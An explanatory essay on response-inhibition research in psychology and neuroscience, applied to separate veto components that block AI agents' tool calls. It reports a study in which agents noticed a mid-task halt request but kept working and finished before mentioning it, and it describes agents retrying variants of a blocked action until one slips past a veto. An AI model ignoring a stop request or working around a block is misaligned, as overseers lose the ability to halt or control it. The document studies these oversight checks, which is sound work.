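# What response-inhibition research says about separate veto modules in AI agents

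## Stopping an action: the human tasks and the AI veto component

Response inhibition is the ability to withhold an action before it starts or cancel one already in preparation. Psychologists measure it mainly with two computer tasks, the go/no-go task and the stop-signal task, in which a person responds quickly on most trials but occasionally has to refrain. Research with the stop-signal task has linked weak inhibition to conditions including attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), substance abuse and obsessive-compulsive behaviour.

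Software developers face a similar problem with AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run commands, edit files or cancel orders. Some agents include a veto component, which is separate from the model that plans and proposes actions (the acting model) and can only block them. People can become worse at stopping when they have a lot to attend to, have worked for a long time, or have to hurry. Whether a veto component weakens under the same conditions matters to anyone who relies on one.

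### One trial of each task

In the go/no-go task, a single stimulus appears and the participant either responds or does nothing. Verbruggen and Logan describe a simple version in *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* (2015), in which the participant must press a key when the letter O appears and leave it alone when an X appears. The participant can make an error by pressing for the X or by failing to press for the O.

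Every trial of the stop-signal task starts as a go trial. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard version, in which a green arrow appears and the participant presses the matching arrow key as fast as possible. On a quarter of the trials, "XX" replaces the arrow after a short, varying interval called the stop-signal delay, and the participant must try not to press the key. This is fairly easy when the delay is short, but harder when it is long because the key press is already under way.

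The go/no-go participant therefore chooses whether to act, while the stop-signal participant has already begun to act and has to cancel the action. Weber, Kemp and Hinder (2026), in *Has stopping stopped making sense?*, call the first action restraint and the second action cancellation. Electrodes over the muscles can detect cancellation. On some successful stop trials, the muscle that would press the key begins to contract, but its activity drops about 160 milliseconds after the stop signal, before the key goes down.

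The tasks are less distinct in practice. When no-go stimuli are rare and trials follow one another rapidly, a participant may start to press before properly identifying the stimulus, and may then have to cancel the press in a go/no-go trial too.

When someone successfully stops, they don't press a key, so researchers can't time the stop directly. They estimate how long it takes using a model in which a going process and a stopping process race each other. They call this estimate the stop-signal reaction time, and in healthy young adults it is usually between 175 and 250 milliseconds.

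### Reacting to a signal and preparing for one

*Proactively Adjusting Stopping* (2023) gives the example of a pedestrian about to step into the street when a driver runs a red light. The pedestrian has no warning and has to stop immediately. This is reactive inhibition, which means stopping an ongoing action in response to a signal or a change of goal. If drivers ran that light every day, the pedestrian could prepare to stop, which psychologists call proactive inhibition.

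In *Towards Conceptual Clarification of Proactive Inhibitory Control*, van den Wildenberg, Ridderinkhof and Wylie (2022) distinguish two forms of preparation, using the example of a driver approaching a traffic light that might change. The driver can keep up speed but be ready to lift the foot off the accelerator, which makes the stop itself faster. Or the driver can slow down, which does not make the stop faster but gives it more time to work.

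Experimenters can measure the slowing by subtracting a person's average response time in a task without stop signals from their average on go trials in a task that has them. They can measure the readiness by checking whether the stop-signal reaction time gets shorter. *The effects of impulsivity and proactive inhibition on reactive inhibition* (2015) compared blocks in which one trial in three had a stop signal with blocks in which one in six did. Participants slowed their responses by a further 91 milliseconds and stopped 38 milliseconds faster when the signals were more frequent. The faster stopping is a less dependable effect than the slowing. In an experiment that van den Wildenberg and colleagues review, a cue before each trial gave the chance of a stop signal as 0%, 24% or 35%. Participants responded more slowly as the chance increased, but their stopping times hardly differed.

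Waiting makes reactive stopping hard to measure. Participants who delay every response in case a stop signal appears will usually manage to stop, but the experimenter will learn little about how fast they can cancel an action. Verbruggen and colleagues therefore recommend limiting stop signals to 25% of trials and telling participants not to wait for them. An engineer building a veto component doesn't have this measurement problem and can make the agent wait.

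### The agent loop and where a veto can sit

An agent works in a loop, which Anthropic describes in the developer documentation for its Claude models. The acting model receives a request, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. It produces either plain text or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a specific tool with specific inputs. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then produces its next step. The loop ends when the model answers without a tool call.

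In Anthropic's worked example, the task is to repair some failing tests. The model first issues a call to run the tests, and three fail. It then issues calls to read two files, edit one of them and rerun the tests, which pass. Finally, it reports the repair in plain text. The model doesn't execute any of these calls itself. GitHub, whose Copilot agent works the same way, describes the software's part of the loop as purely mechanical, because the software runs whatever tool the model calls.

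This leaves a gap between the proposal and the action where a veto component fits naturally. In an example from Anthropic, a small script searches each proposed command for "rm -rf", which on many systems deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. If the script finds those characters, the software blocks the call and gives the model the reason. Otherwise, the script returns no decision and the call moves on to the usual permission rules. The script is a veto component in the strict sense because it can deny a call but cannot approve one.

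A check of this kind is a blocking check, meaning that the action waits for the verdict. The nearest human task is go/no-go, since nothing has started yet, but go/no-go participants are told to be quick and can press before they finish judging. A blocking check with no time limit can take as long as it needs, and a slow verdict delays the action rather than letting a wrong one through. If there is a time limit, the outcome depends on whether the system is fail-open, so that the action proceeds when no verdict arrives, or fail-closed, so that the software refuses it. In GitHub's software, a check that returns no decision lets the tool run, whereas OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers of agents for cybersecurity work to fail closed if a review times out.

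A veto can also run alongside the action. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes checks on a user's request that, by default, start at the same moment as the agent to save time. It warns that the model may already have run tools by the time a check rejects the request. The stop-signal task is the better comparison here, because a correct verdict that comes too late does not stop the action. The software also allows checks on a tool's output after the tool has run, which can keep the output from the model but cannot prevent the action.

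The remaining possibility is that the acting model restrains itself, either by never proposing the action or by breaking off a task when told to. This restraint involves no separate component and depends on the same conversation as the work. That conversation grows with every tool result. When it nears the model's limit, Anthropic's software replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit specific early instructions. A script outside the conversation is not affected by this, but a second model that reads the whole conversation before each verdict would be to some extent. A separate veto component is therefore not necessarily protected from load.

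Agents also differ from laboratory participants in what happens after a successful stop. The participant's trial ends, but when software blocks a tool call, the acting model receives a rejection message and typically tries another way. A veto component may therefore have to evaluate several versions of the same bad action, and the action goes through if the component misses even one.

### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

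A veto component makes a miss when it lets through an action it should have stopped, and a false alarm when it blocks one it should have allowed. The hit rate is the share of bad actions it blocks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good actions it blocks. In human studies, these labels are often reversed because the key press counts as the "yes" response. Pressing the key for a no-go stimulus is then a false alarm, although it is the same kind of error as a veto component's miss.

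Neither rate means much alone. A component that blocks everything has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study judgements on uncertain evidence, separates two things that the rates mix together. Sensitivity is how well the detector tells bad actions from good ones. The criterion is how much evidence it requires before it blocks. The formulas are

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

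$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\,]$$

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.98) is about 2. A d' of zero means that the detector cannot tell the two kinds of action apart.

Take two veto components, with rates borrowed from a memory-test example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. One blocks 84% of bad actions and 16% of good ones, which gives d' = 2 and c = 0. The other blocks 98% of bad actions and 50% of good ones. It looks much stricter, and it is, but its d' is also about 2. Only the criterion has moved, to about −1. The second component is no better at recognising a bad action; it simply blocks on weaker evidence. (Psychologists call a high criterion "conservative". For a veto component that is the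 permissive setting, since it means fewer blocks.)

d' is independent of the criterion only if the evidence from both kinds of case follows a normal curve with the same spread (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). We cannot confirm this from a single pair of rates.

The share of blocks that are correct depends on the base rate, which is the share of all actions that ought to be stopped. Suppose the first component judges 1,000 actions at the laboratory's usual base rate of 25%. It correctly blocks 210 of the 250 bad actions and wrongly blocks 120 of the 750 good ones, so nearly two blocks in three are correct. At a base rate of 1%, with the same d' and criterion, it blocks about 8 of the 10 bad actions and 158 of the 990 good ones, so only one block in twenty is correct. People who have to deal with the blocks will find that many false alarms hard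 to tolerate and will be tempted to raise the criterion, which would cause more misses. Misses matter more when an agent makes repeated attempts. If it proposed five variants of one bad action and the verdicts were independent, the component would block all five only 42% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to a model that has to stop itself. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analytical tasks, some of which they should finish (GO) and some of which they should break off because a prerequisite has failed (NO-GO). Explicit permission to stop raised the NO-GO accuracy of the model GPT-6-astra from 23% to 79% and cut its GO accuracy from 82% to 67%. If every GO error was a needless stop, the model made fewer misses and more false alarms, but its d' also rose from about 0.2 to 1.2, meaning it became better at telling the two kinds of task apart. That is a strong assumption, since an agent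 can also fail a GO task by getting the analysis wrong.

### What would count as the same failure

An AI system's failures to stop can resemble a person's to three degrees. In the loosest resemblance, the system and the person both fail more often under the same conditions, such as towards the end of a long session. In a closer one, the same equations fit both, and the same quantity in those equations changes. In the closest, the failures have the same cause.

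A similar pattern of errors does not establish a common cause, and human research alone gives enough reason to keep the grades separate. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this is usually because their criterion has shifted, not because they have become worse at seeing faults, and the remedies based on this finding would fail if the cause were a loss of sensitivity. A veto component whose hit rate fell over a long session would show the same pattern, but it might have lost sensitivity, for instance because the instruction forbidding an action was now far back in a long text. Adjusting its threshold would then only exchange misses for false alarms.

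Children with ADHD have longer estimated stopping times on the stop-signal task. Weber and colleagues report that newer models, which estimate the whole spread of stopping times instead of one average, find a longer tail of very slow stops in these children but no difference in typical stopping speed. This pattern points to lapses of attention rather than the general slowness in cancelling actions that researchers had inferred for years.

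Researchers can model both human tasks as a race between going and stopping. Yet *A supramodal role of the basal ganglia in memory and motor inhibition* (2018), a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, found no significant overlap between the two tasks in the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that help to control movement. The same model can therefore fit two tasks that may depend on partly different brain mechanisms, so a good fit to an AI system's errors is weak evidence that the system fails for the same reasons people do.

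AI agents can also notice a halt request and keep working, a failure that a stop-signal task would score the same as inattention. In the main mid-task experiment of *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), none of the 40 agents, which ran on two OpenAI models, stopped when a halt request reached them partway through a job. Many had noticed the request, but they tended to finish the remaining steps and write their summary before mentioning it.

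## The stop-signal task: stopping as a race

Logan and Cowan's independent race model, published in 1984, is the standard account of the stop-signal task. In this model, the go stimulus starts a go process and the stop signal starts a stop process, and the two run in parallel without affecting each other. The participant withholds the response if the stop process finishes first, but responds despite the stop signal if the go process does.

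In *The Stop-Signal Paradigm*, Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan trace the idea of a race, which predates Logan and Cowan's model, to Vince, who observed in 1948 that participants could not stop when the signal came more than 50 milliseconds after the go stimulus. In 1973 Ollman proposed that people set themselves a deadline for responding and stop if they detect the signal before it. Ollman's version required the finishing times to follow particular distributions, and the data did not support it. Logan and Cowan's version works with any distributions, which helped it spread into psychiatry, pharmacology and neuroscience. But because it is so general, it measures how long stopping takes without explaining how stopping happens. Matzke and colleagues compare it in this respect to signal detection theory, which is equally general and does not explain the underlying mechanism either.

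In the simplest form of the model, the stopping time is the same on every trial. The stop process then finishes at a fixed moment, the stop-signal delay (SSD) plus the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT), and any response faster than that escapes:

$$P(\text{escape}) = P(T_{go} < SSD + SSRT) = \int_0^{SSD+SSRT} f_{go}(t)\,dt$$

Here T_go is the time the go process takes on a given trial and f_go is the distribution of those times.

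Suppose a participant's go times follow a normal curve with a mean of 500 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 100, and stopping takes 220 milliseconds. If the stop signal comes 200 milliseconds after the go stimulus, the stop process finishes at 420 milliseconds. That is 0.8 standard deviations below the mean go time, so about 21% of responses are fast enough to escape. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, the stop process finishes at 520 milliseconds, and about 58% escape. With a delay of 280 milliseconds, it finishes at the mean go time, and half escape.

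A graph of the escape rate against the delay is called an inhibition function. It rises from near zero at short delays to near one at long delays, and its position depends as much on the speed of going as on the speed of stopping. If the participant in the example slowed down by 50 milliseconds on average, the escape rate at the 300-millisecond delay would fall from 58% to 38%, even though stopping would take as long as before. Similarly, a parallel check on an AI agent will catch more actions when the tools are slow, even though the check itself is no better.

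### Working backwards to the stopping time

Researchers cannot observe when the go process would have finished on a trial where the participant stops, so the model uses go times from trials without a stop signal. This is valid only if the go process has the same distribution of finishing times whether or not a stop signal appears, an assumption called context independence. The model also assumes stochastic independence, which means that on any one trial, the go process's finishing time is unrelated to the stop process's finishing time.

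Given those assumptions, researchers can estimate a participant's stopping time from how often they fail to stop. In the integration method, researchers rank the participant's go times from fastest to slowest, find the time whose position in the ranking matches the proportion of stop trials with a response, and subtract the average stop-signal delay. In an example from Verbruggen and colleagues, a participant has 200 go trials and responds on 45% of stop trials, so the relevant time is the 90th fastest. If that time is 487 milliseconds and the average delay is 267, the estimated stopping time is 220 milliseconds.

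Many studies have used the mean method, an easy shortcut that subtracts the average delay from the average go time. But go times usually have a long tail of slow responses, which raises the average and therefore the estimate. In simulations for the 2019 consensus guide, the integration method was generally less biased and more reliable, provided that researchers assigned the longest go time to each go trial without a response. The integration method underestimates the stopping time when participants slow down gradually over a session, so Matzke and colleagues advise applying it to short blocks of trials instead of the whole experiment.

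Forty-five researchers agreed on the guide's twelve recommendations, most of which protect the borrowed go times. The go task should be an ordinary choice between two responses. If it is too easy, participants respond so fast that the stop signal has to come almost immediately after the go stimulus, and may interfere with seeing that stimulus. A go task that is too hard may disturb the stop process. The stop signal should be conspicuous, because the estimated stopping time includes the time it takes to notice the signal.

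The delay should adapt to the participant. Typically the computer lengthens it by 50 milliseconds after each successful stop and shortens it by 50 after each failure, so it settles where the participant fails to stop on about half of the stop-signal trials. This tracking procedure needs fewer trials than a set of fixed delays. It also concentrates them in the middle of the inhibition function, where minor departures from independence affect the estimate least.

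Verbruggen and colleagues recommend at least 50 stop trials per person for comparing groups, and warn that this may be too few to measure an individual. They advise against any estimate for a participant who responds on fewer than 25% or more than 75% of stop trials. In the race model, only fast responses can finish before the stop process, so escaped responses should be faster on average than go responses. In the worked example, they would average about 360 milliseconds at the 200-millisecond delay and about 430 at the 300-millisecond delay, against 500 for all go responses. If a participant's escaped responses are slower than the go responses, context independence has failed and the calculation is meaningless, so the estimate should be withheld in this case too.

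### Stops that never begin

The basic race model takes for granted that every stop signal starts a stop process. Sometimes it does not, perhaps because the participant was not attending to the signal. On such a trial, called a trigger failure, the go process runs alone and the response is certain to escape. If p is the probability of a trigger failure, the escape rate becomes

$$P(\text{escape}) = p + (1-p)\,P(T_{go} < SSD + SSRT)$$

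The table shows the worked example with 10% trigger failures and, for comparison, with a stop process that always starts but takes 245 milliseconds instead of 220.

| Stop-signal delay | Escapes: 220 ms stop, always begins | Escapes: 220 ms stop, 10% trigger failures | Escapes: 245 ms stop, always begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.3% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 100 ms | 4% | 13% | 6% |
| 200 ms | 21% | 29% | 29% |
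| 300 ms | 58% | 62% | 67% |
| 400 ms | 88% | 90% | 93% |

At a delay of 200 milliseconds, both faults raise the escape rate from 21% to 29%, so a researcher who measured only at that delay would calculate the same stopping time, 245 milliseconds, for both. At zero delay, a slow stop process has nearly all the time it needs and almost always wins the race, but a stop process that never starts gains nothing from the early signal, so errors level off at 10% however early the signal comes. This floor distinguishes a missing stop from a slow one, which matters in practice because more time helps a veto only if it has started. Testing a parallel check on an AI agent at a range of delays could show whether it has the same floor.

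The floor is hard to see in human data because the tracking procedure rarely uses short delays. Most participants stop successfully at those delays, and the computer then lengthens the delay. Matzke, Love and Heathcote (2016), in *A Bayesian approach for estimating the probability of trigger failures*, use a statistical model that doesn't require observing the floor directly. It treats the escaped responses as a mixture. Some come from trials on which only the go process ran, so they follow the full distribution of go times. Others come from trials on which the go process finished before the stop process, so they are mostly fast. The model uses this mixture and the escape rates to jointly estimate the probability of a trigger failure and the whole distribution of stopping times.

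On simulated data with a known trigger-failure rate, the method recovered that rate adequately from 250 stop trials for a single participant. Methods that ignored trigger failures overestimated the stopping time, as expected from the table. For healthy volunteers from two older studies, the method estimated that trigger failures occurred on 7% of stop trials in the first study (13 people) and 10% in the second (30 people). The second study had used fixed delays, including very short ones, yet only about a third of its participants showed a visible floor. Matzke and colleagues suggest that future experiments use short fixed delays on some stop trials, to expose trigger failures, and the tracking procedure on the rest.

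Estimates of how often trigger failures happen vary widely. *Reliability of triggering the stop process is related to prefrontal-subthalamic hyperdirect pathway* (2025) found them in every participant, at rates from 2.5% to 45%. People with more trigger failures also had longer estimated stopping times, with a correlation of 0.55, though part of this correlation may arise because undetected trigger failures inflate conventional estimates of stopping time. *Failing to attend versus failing to stop* (2022) used movement recordings to identify trials on which a person seemed to have had enough time to stop but did not. Only about 1% of stop trials met this criterion, and most participants had none. Button-press versions of the task usually give rates of 4% to 18%. Differences in both the tasks and the measures probably contribute to the gap, so it would be a mistake to quote any one figure as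 the human rate.

The best-known use of the method concerns schizophrenia. People with the diagnosis have longer estimated stopping times than healthy volunteers, and researchers had taken this as evidence of impaired inhibition. In *Failures of cognitive control or attention*, Matzke, Hughes and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the same two older studies, this time including the patients (17 in one study and 10 in the other). Trigger failures were about twice as common in patients (roughly 17.5%) as in healthy volunteers (8.5%). Once the model allowed for these failures, the difference in stopping time between the groups shrank from 31 to 25 milliseconds in one study and from 70 to 40 in the other.

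Patients were still somewhat slower to stop. Their whole distribution of stopping times had shifted later, without a longer tail. Matzke and colleagues argue that such a uniform shift reflects a delay in registering the signal, whereas a weak stop process would have produced a longer tail. They therefore attribute the patients' difficulty mostly or entirely to attention to the stop signal, not to inhibition itself.

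The samples were small, and the evidence was much stronger in one study than in the other. In the study with 17 patients, the plausible range for their trigger-failure rate was 7% to 32%, which includes nearly all of the range for the volunteers. The interpretation of the leftover slowing is also debatable. In ADHD, researchers have linked lapses of attention to the longer tail of the distribution. If a shift and a longer tail can both indicate inattention, the shape of the distribution alone cannot establish what the slowing means. The finding that trigger failures accounted for part of the apparent slowness in stopping does not depend on that interpretation and is better supported.

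### When stopping slows the response instead

Bissett, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks*, questioned the assumption behind all of these estimates. They gathered 860,568 trials from 675 people in 25 experimental conditions and tested whether escaped responses are faster than ordinary ones. They compared each failed stop with the go trial immediately before it, so that gradual changes in a participant's speed would not affect the comparison.

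Because the tracking procedure produces few failures at short delays, the team also ran two experiments with fixed delays, each with 24 people. One used eleven delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds, each presented 48 times to every participant. Escaped responses were slower than the preceding go responses at delays of 0, 50 and 100 milliseconds, but the difference was statistically significant only at 0. The other experiment used five delays, the shortest of which was 100 milliseconds. At that delay, escaped responses were again slower, but not significantly.

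The evidence comes mainly from data pooled across all 25 conditions. Escaped responses were on average slower than go responses at delays below 200 milliseconds, and the effect was significant at short delays but seldom appeared at longer ones. When Bissett and colleagues analysed the conditions one at a time, only six showed a significant effect, which they attributed to the small number of failed stops at short delays. The pattern held for fast and slow participants, for tones and visual signals, and for key presses and eye movements.

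The race model cannot produce this result. It predicts the fastest escapes at the shortest delays, because only an exceptionally quick response can beat a stop process that started so early. In the worked example, escapes at a delay of 100 milliseconds would average about 280 milliseconds. Trigger failures do not explain the result either, because they leave the go process undisturbed and so can make escaped responses as slow as ordinary go responses but no slower. Something on these trials must have delayed the response without preventing it.

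Short delays are common. In the conditions that used tracking, 53% of stop trials had delays of 200 milliseconds or less. When Bissett and colleagues left out delays below 200 milliseconds, estimated stopping times became shorter in 24 of the 25 conditions. Some shortening would be expected even if the race model were true, because stopping times vary from trial to trial, and the integration method then gives lower estimates at longer delays. The reversal of a type of published finding is more troubling. In one dataset, participants seemed to stop faster when stop signals were more frequent, but only people whose delays had mostly been short showed the effect.

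Other studies suggest that the size of the problem depends on how hard the go task is. *Proactively Adjusting Stopping*, which found faster stopping when signals were frequent, ran four checks for violations, including the one from Bissett's team, and found none. Its participants did the standard arrow task, which is very simple. *The Difficulty in Numerical Computation Impacts Motor Decisions in a Stop‐Signal Task* (2026) varied the difficulty of the go decision directly. For the easiest comparisons of numbers, escaped responses averaged 483 milliseconds and go responses 545, as the race model predicts. For the hardest, the averages were 550 and 571, a difference that was not statistically significant. The averages show no severe violation at either difficulty, but more participants violated the assumption when the comparisons were hard.

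*Design issues and solutions for stop-signal data* (2021) reports that 524 of 8,464 participants (6.2%) in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study had escaped responses that were slower on average than their go responses, which suggests that they violated the assumption. The study's design may have contributed, since the go stimulus was on screen for less time in stop trials. The comparison also misses some violations, because it detects interference only when the slowing outweighs the natural speed advantage of escaped responses.

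### A race between processes that interact

Neuroscientists had already given psychologists a reason to doubt strict independence. Recordings from monkeys show that the nerve cells involved in starting an eye movement and those involved in holding the gaze still suppress one another. Boucher, Palmeri and colleagues (2007), in *Inhibitory control in mind and brain*, asked how a network of interacting cells could produce behaviour that looks like an independent race. Their answer, the interactive race model, has a go unit and a stop unit whose activity builds up over time. The movement begins if the go unit reaches a threshold. In simplified form, its activity changes at each small step in time by

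$$\Delta a_{go} = \mu_{go} - k\,a_{go} - \beta\,a_{stop} + \text{noise}$$

The first term is the input that drives the go unit, and the second is a leak that keeps its activity from growing without limit. The third is the interaction, through which the stop unit inhibits the go unit more strongly as the stop unit becomes more active. β sets the strength of this inhibition.

The team fitted the model to data from two monkeys that had to cancel eye movements. The model matched both the behaviour and the nerve-cell recordings best when the stop unit acted late, briefly and very strongly. For most of the stopping time, then, the animal is still registering the signal, and the go process continues undisturbed until the stop unit interrupts it in the last moments. This explains why the independent race model can be wrong about the mechanism and still give a good estimate of how long stopping takes.

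Logan, Yamaguchi and colleagues later revised the model in *Inhibitory control in mind and brain 2.0*, proposing that the stop process blocks input to the go unit instead of directly suppressing its activity. Without input, the go unit's activity levels off or decays and never reaches the threshold. The original model predicted a steeper fall in go activity than the recordings showed, and the blocked-input model fit the recordings better.

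Interaction alone does not explain the slow escapes that Bissett's team later found. In both models, the go process works the same way on stop trials as on go trials until the stop process intervenes, and that intervention is normally strong enough to cancel the response. Bissett and colleagues could reproduce their results only by changing the models so that the stop process was much weaker on some trials. A weak stop process slows the response without cancelling it. The slowing is greatest at short delays because the weak inhibition has more time to act before the response is complete.

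Bissett's team also considered that short delays might be a special case. Two stimuli in quick succession might blur together or compete for attention, delaying both processes. If short delays are special, researchers can discard them and keep the standard method. If weak stops occur at every delay but go unnoticed at the longer ones, every estimate of stopping time contains some error and the field needs a new model. The team could not tell from its simulations which explanation was right, because it chose the parameters by hand and did not fit the models to the data.

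The method of Matzke, Love and Heathcote assumes that the stop process either starts or does not. If the weak-stop explanation is right, the process can also start weakly, and some trials now classed as trigger failures may be weak attempts to stop. A script that either blocks an agent's tool call or lets it run has no such intermediate state, so its failures to return a verdict should be easier to count than a person's trigger failures.

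### The point of no return

The race model implies that every action has a last moment at which a stop signal can still stop it. In the worked example, a signal at 270 milliseconds can stop a response due at 500 milliseconds, but a signal at 290 cannot. Laboratory participants respond to a stimulus, but people start many everyday actions without an external prompt. A slow electrical change called the readiness potential begins to build up over the brain's motor areas about a second or more before a spontaneous movement. Its early onset raised the question of whether people can still veto a movement once the brain has begun to prepare it.

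*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes a 2016 experiment in which Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested this with a game between a person and a computer. Ten participants faced a light and could press a button on the floor with one foot whenever they liked. They won a point for pressing while the light was green and lost one for pressing after it turned red. At first the computer turned the light red at random times. The researchers then used the recorded brain activity to train a program to predict upcoming movements, and in later rounds the computer turned the light red as soon as the program predicted one. Electrodes on the calf showed when the leg muscle began to contract.

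Participants beat the computer on about two trials in three when the red light came on at random, but on only about one in three once the computer was predicting their movements. On roughly 20% of trials in the later rounds, they pressed the button after the light had turned red. On another 15% or so, the muscle began to contract but they stopped before pressing.

Participants hardly ever began to move if the light turned red more than 200 milliseconds before the muscle would have become active. If it turned red later, they could not avoid starting, but they could sometimes stop before reaching the button. The readiness potential had begun much earlier, so its onset did not commit anyone to moving.

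When the light turned red early and no movement followed, the participant might have cancelled a movement or might never have been about to make one. On 40% of trials, the computer recorded its prediction silently and left the light green. Many of these silent predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before a movement, so the program could detect movements that early, and participants probably cancelled some of them when the light did turn red. The researchers also found a second sign of movement preparation, a drop in certain brain rhythms, on the ambiguous trials in the later rounds but not on trials with random signals, so at least some of these ambiguous trials were real cancellations.

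The 200-millisecond figure is an average. Over a range of times, the same signal sometimes came early enough to stop the action and sometimes did not. In an earlier experiment, which *Probing for Intentions* compares with this one, Matsuhashi and Hallett put the point of no return at about 130 milliseconds before the action. Both figures leave most of the preparation open to a veto. The Berlin result is close to the usual range of stop-signal reaction times, which suggests that the limit may simply be the time it takes to notice a signal and act on it. Matzke and colleagues allow for a final stage of responding that cannot be stopped once it starts, but the evidence they review indicates that this stage is very brief.

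Whether a stop signal comes too late also depends on which event it has to prevent. A red light 100 milliseconds before the muscle contracts is too late to prevent the contraction but may be early enough to prevent the button press. An AI agent's action can also have several cutoffs for stopping it. A check that runs alongside a command to delete a folder may be too late to save the first file but still in time to save the rest.

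The Berlin group advises against using a person's predicted intentions to trigger any critical action. A machine that did this could respond before the person moved, but the person would lose their last chance to reconsider.

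## Does the brain have a separate module for stopping?

The race model treats going and stopping as separate processes but does not specify what in the brain carries them out. For more than twenty years, neuroscientists have disagreed about whether the brain has a module for stopping, meaning a part that does only that, much as an agent's veto component can only block. The main candidate is the right inferior frontal cortex, an area low on the side of the right frontal lobe.

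### The proposed stopping circuit

Aron, Durston and colleagues (2007), in *Converging Evidence for a Fronto-Basal-Ganglia Network for Inhibitory Control of Action*, traced a route by which this area could halt a movement by undoing the steps that start one. To start a movement, planning areas of the cortex excite the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia. The striatum inhibits the globus pallidus, which otherwise inhibits the thalamus. The thalamus can then excite the motor cortex, which sends the command to the muscles.

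To stop the movement, the right inferior frontal cortex sends a signal to the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. The subthalamic nucleus excites the globus pallidus, which inhibits the thalamus again, so the motor cortex loses the input it needs. This route skips the striatum, so researchers call it the hyperdirect pathway. The pre-supplementary motor area, near the top of the frontal lobe, has nerve-fibre connections to both the right inferior frontal cortex and the region of the subthalamic nucleus. It also contributes to stopping, although Aron and colleagues left its exact role open.

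The circuit is fast but unselective. According to The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Control*, it suppresses movement even in parts of the body uninvolved in the cancelled response. A slower route through the striatum can stop one particular action without suppressing others.

Some of the evidence for the circuit comes from animals. In rats, damage to the subthalamic nucleus, one part of the frontal cortex or one part of the striatum impairs stopping. Damage to several neighbouring areas has no effect. The hyperdirect pathway bypasses the striatum, so the striatal result suggests that stopping also depends on other pathways.

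### Damage and stimulation in people

The claim about the right inferior frontal cortex depends heavily on a small patient study, *Stop-signal inhibition disrupted by damage to right inferior frontal gyrus in humans* (Aron, Fletcher and colleagues, 2003). The team gave the stop-signal task to 18 people with right frontal lobe damage and 16 healthy volunteers. The patients took an estimated 239 milliseconds to stop, compared with 189 for the volunteers.

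The team then measured how much of each patient's damage fell in each of five frontal regions. Patients with more damage to the inferior frontal region took longer to stop, with a correlation of 0.83. Damage to two other regions also correlated with slower stopping, but more weakly, and neither correlation held once the team accounted for inferior frontal damage. The patients were also slower at ordinary go responses (582 milliseconds against 472), but that slowing was almost unrelated to the amount of inferior frontal damage. People with damage to the left frontal lobe stopped faster than those with damage to the right.

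Eighteen patients is a small sample for comparing five regions, and the team acknowledged that damage to two of the regions varied too little to rule them out. A later study by Krämer and colleagues did not reproduce the result. Only one of its five patients with right frontal damage had an abnormally long stopping time, and three whose damage included the inferior frontal cortex did not. But the brain can reorganise after an injury, so normal performance years later doesn't prove that the damaged area had no role. *Hierarchical Organization of Bilateral Prefrontal‐Basal Ganglia Circuits for Response Inhibition Control* cites evidence that the left hemisphere can compensate when the right inferior frontal cortex is damaged.

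Electrical stimulation avoids this problem because its effect is immediate. Aron, Robbins and Poldrack (2014), in *Right inferior frontal cortex*, cite an experiment in which researchers applied two brief pulses directly to the area just before a response was due. The pulses slowed the response more than pulses to a control site did, and the effect was stronger on trials that called for braking. Aron and colleagues conclude that the area is part of a brake that can slow, pause or completely stop an action.

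### The same area responds to other signals

A stop signal is rare and important, and the participant has to notice it. A brain area that becomes active after the signal might therefore be detecting it rather than stopping the movement.

Hampshire, Chamberlain and colleagues (2010), in *The role of the right inferior frontal gyrus*, tried to separate these possibilities by keeping the signal the same and changing what it meant. Fourteen people in a brain scanner watched three blocks of 262 left and right arrows. In each block, an upward arrow followed 68 of them. Participants silently counted the upward arrows in one block, pressed a key for each one in another, and used them as a signal to withhold a key press in the last. The stopping block came last so that participants would not associate the upward arrow with stopping during the other two.

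The right inferior frontal cortex was active in all three blocks. It responded least during counting, but no more strongly during stopping than during pressing. Stopping was much harder, with an average of 13.9 errors compared with 0.9 for pressing, so a region specialised for stopping should have responded most during stopping.

*Recent advances in understanding neural systems that support inhibitory control* (Banich and Depue, 2015) describes a similar result from Chatham and colleagues. A signal on a quarter of trials meant "stop" in some blocks and "respond a second time" in others. Both versions activated overlapping parts of the right inferior frontal cortex, and the patterns of activity there were similar. A computer program trained on each person's pattern in the double-response blocks could tell the same people apart in the stop blocks. A program trained on activity in the motor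 cortex could not do this reliably, which is expected because the motor cortex does different things when a person stops and when they respond again.

Hampshire and Sharp developed these findings into a general account in *Contrasting network and modular perspectives on inhibitory control* (2015). Groups of nerve cells throughout the cortex compete by inhibiting their neighbours. Hampshire and Sharp propose that networks in the frontal and parietal lobes influence this competition to suit the current goal, whether that is remembering a number, switching tasks or keeping still. Stopping would then be ordinary control applied to an action and would not need its own mechanism.

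### Aron and colleagues' reply

Aron, Robbins and Poldrack had answered an earlier version of this argument in 2014. They replied to the charge that the frontal lobes contain no inhibitory module by saying that "we nowhere claimed such a module". They had meant only that the right inferior frontal cortex was the one prefrontal region that carried out inhibition, and they had expected it to work within a wider network. This is more modest than what Aron and colleagues claimed in 2003, when they presented their lesion result as showing that response inhibition "can be localized to a discrete region" of the prefrontal cortex.

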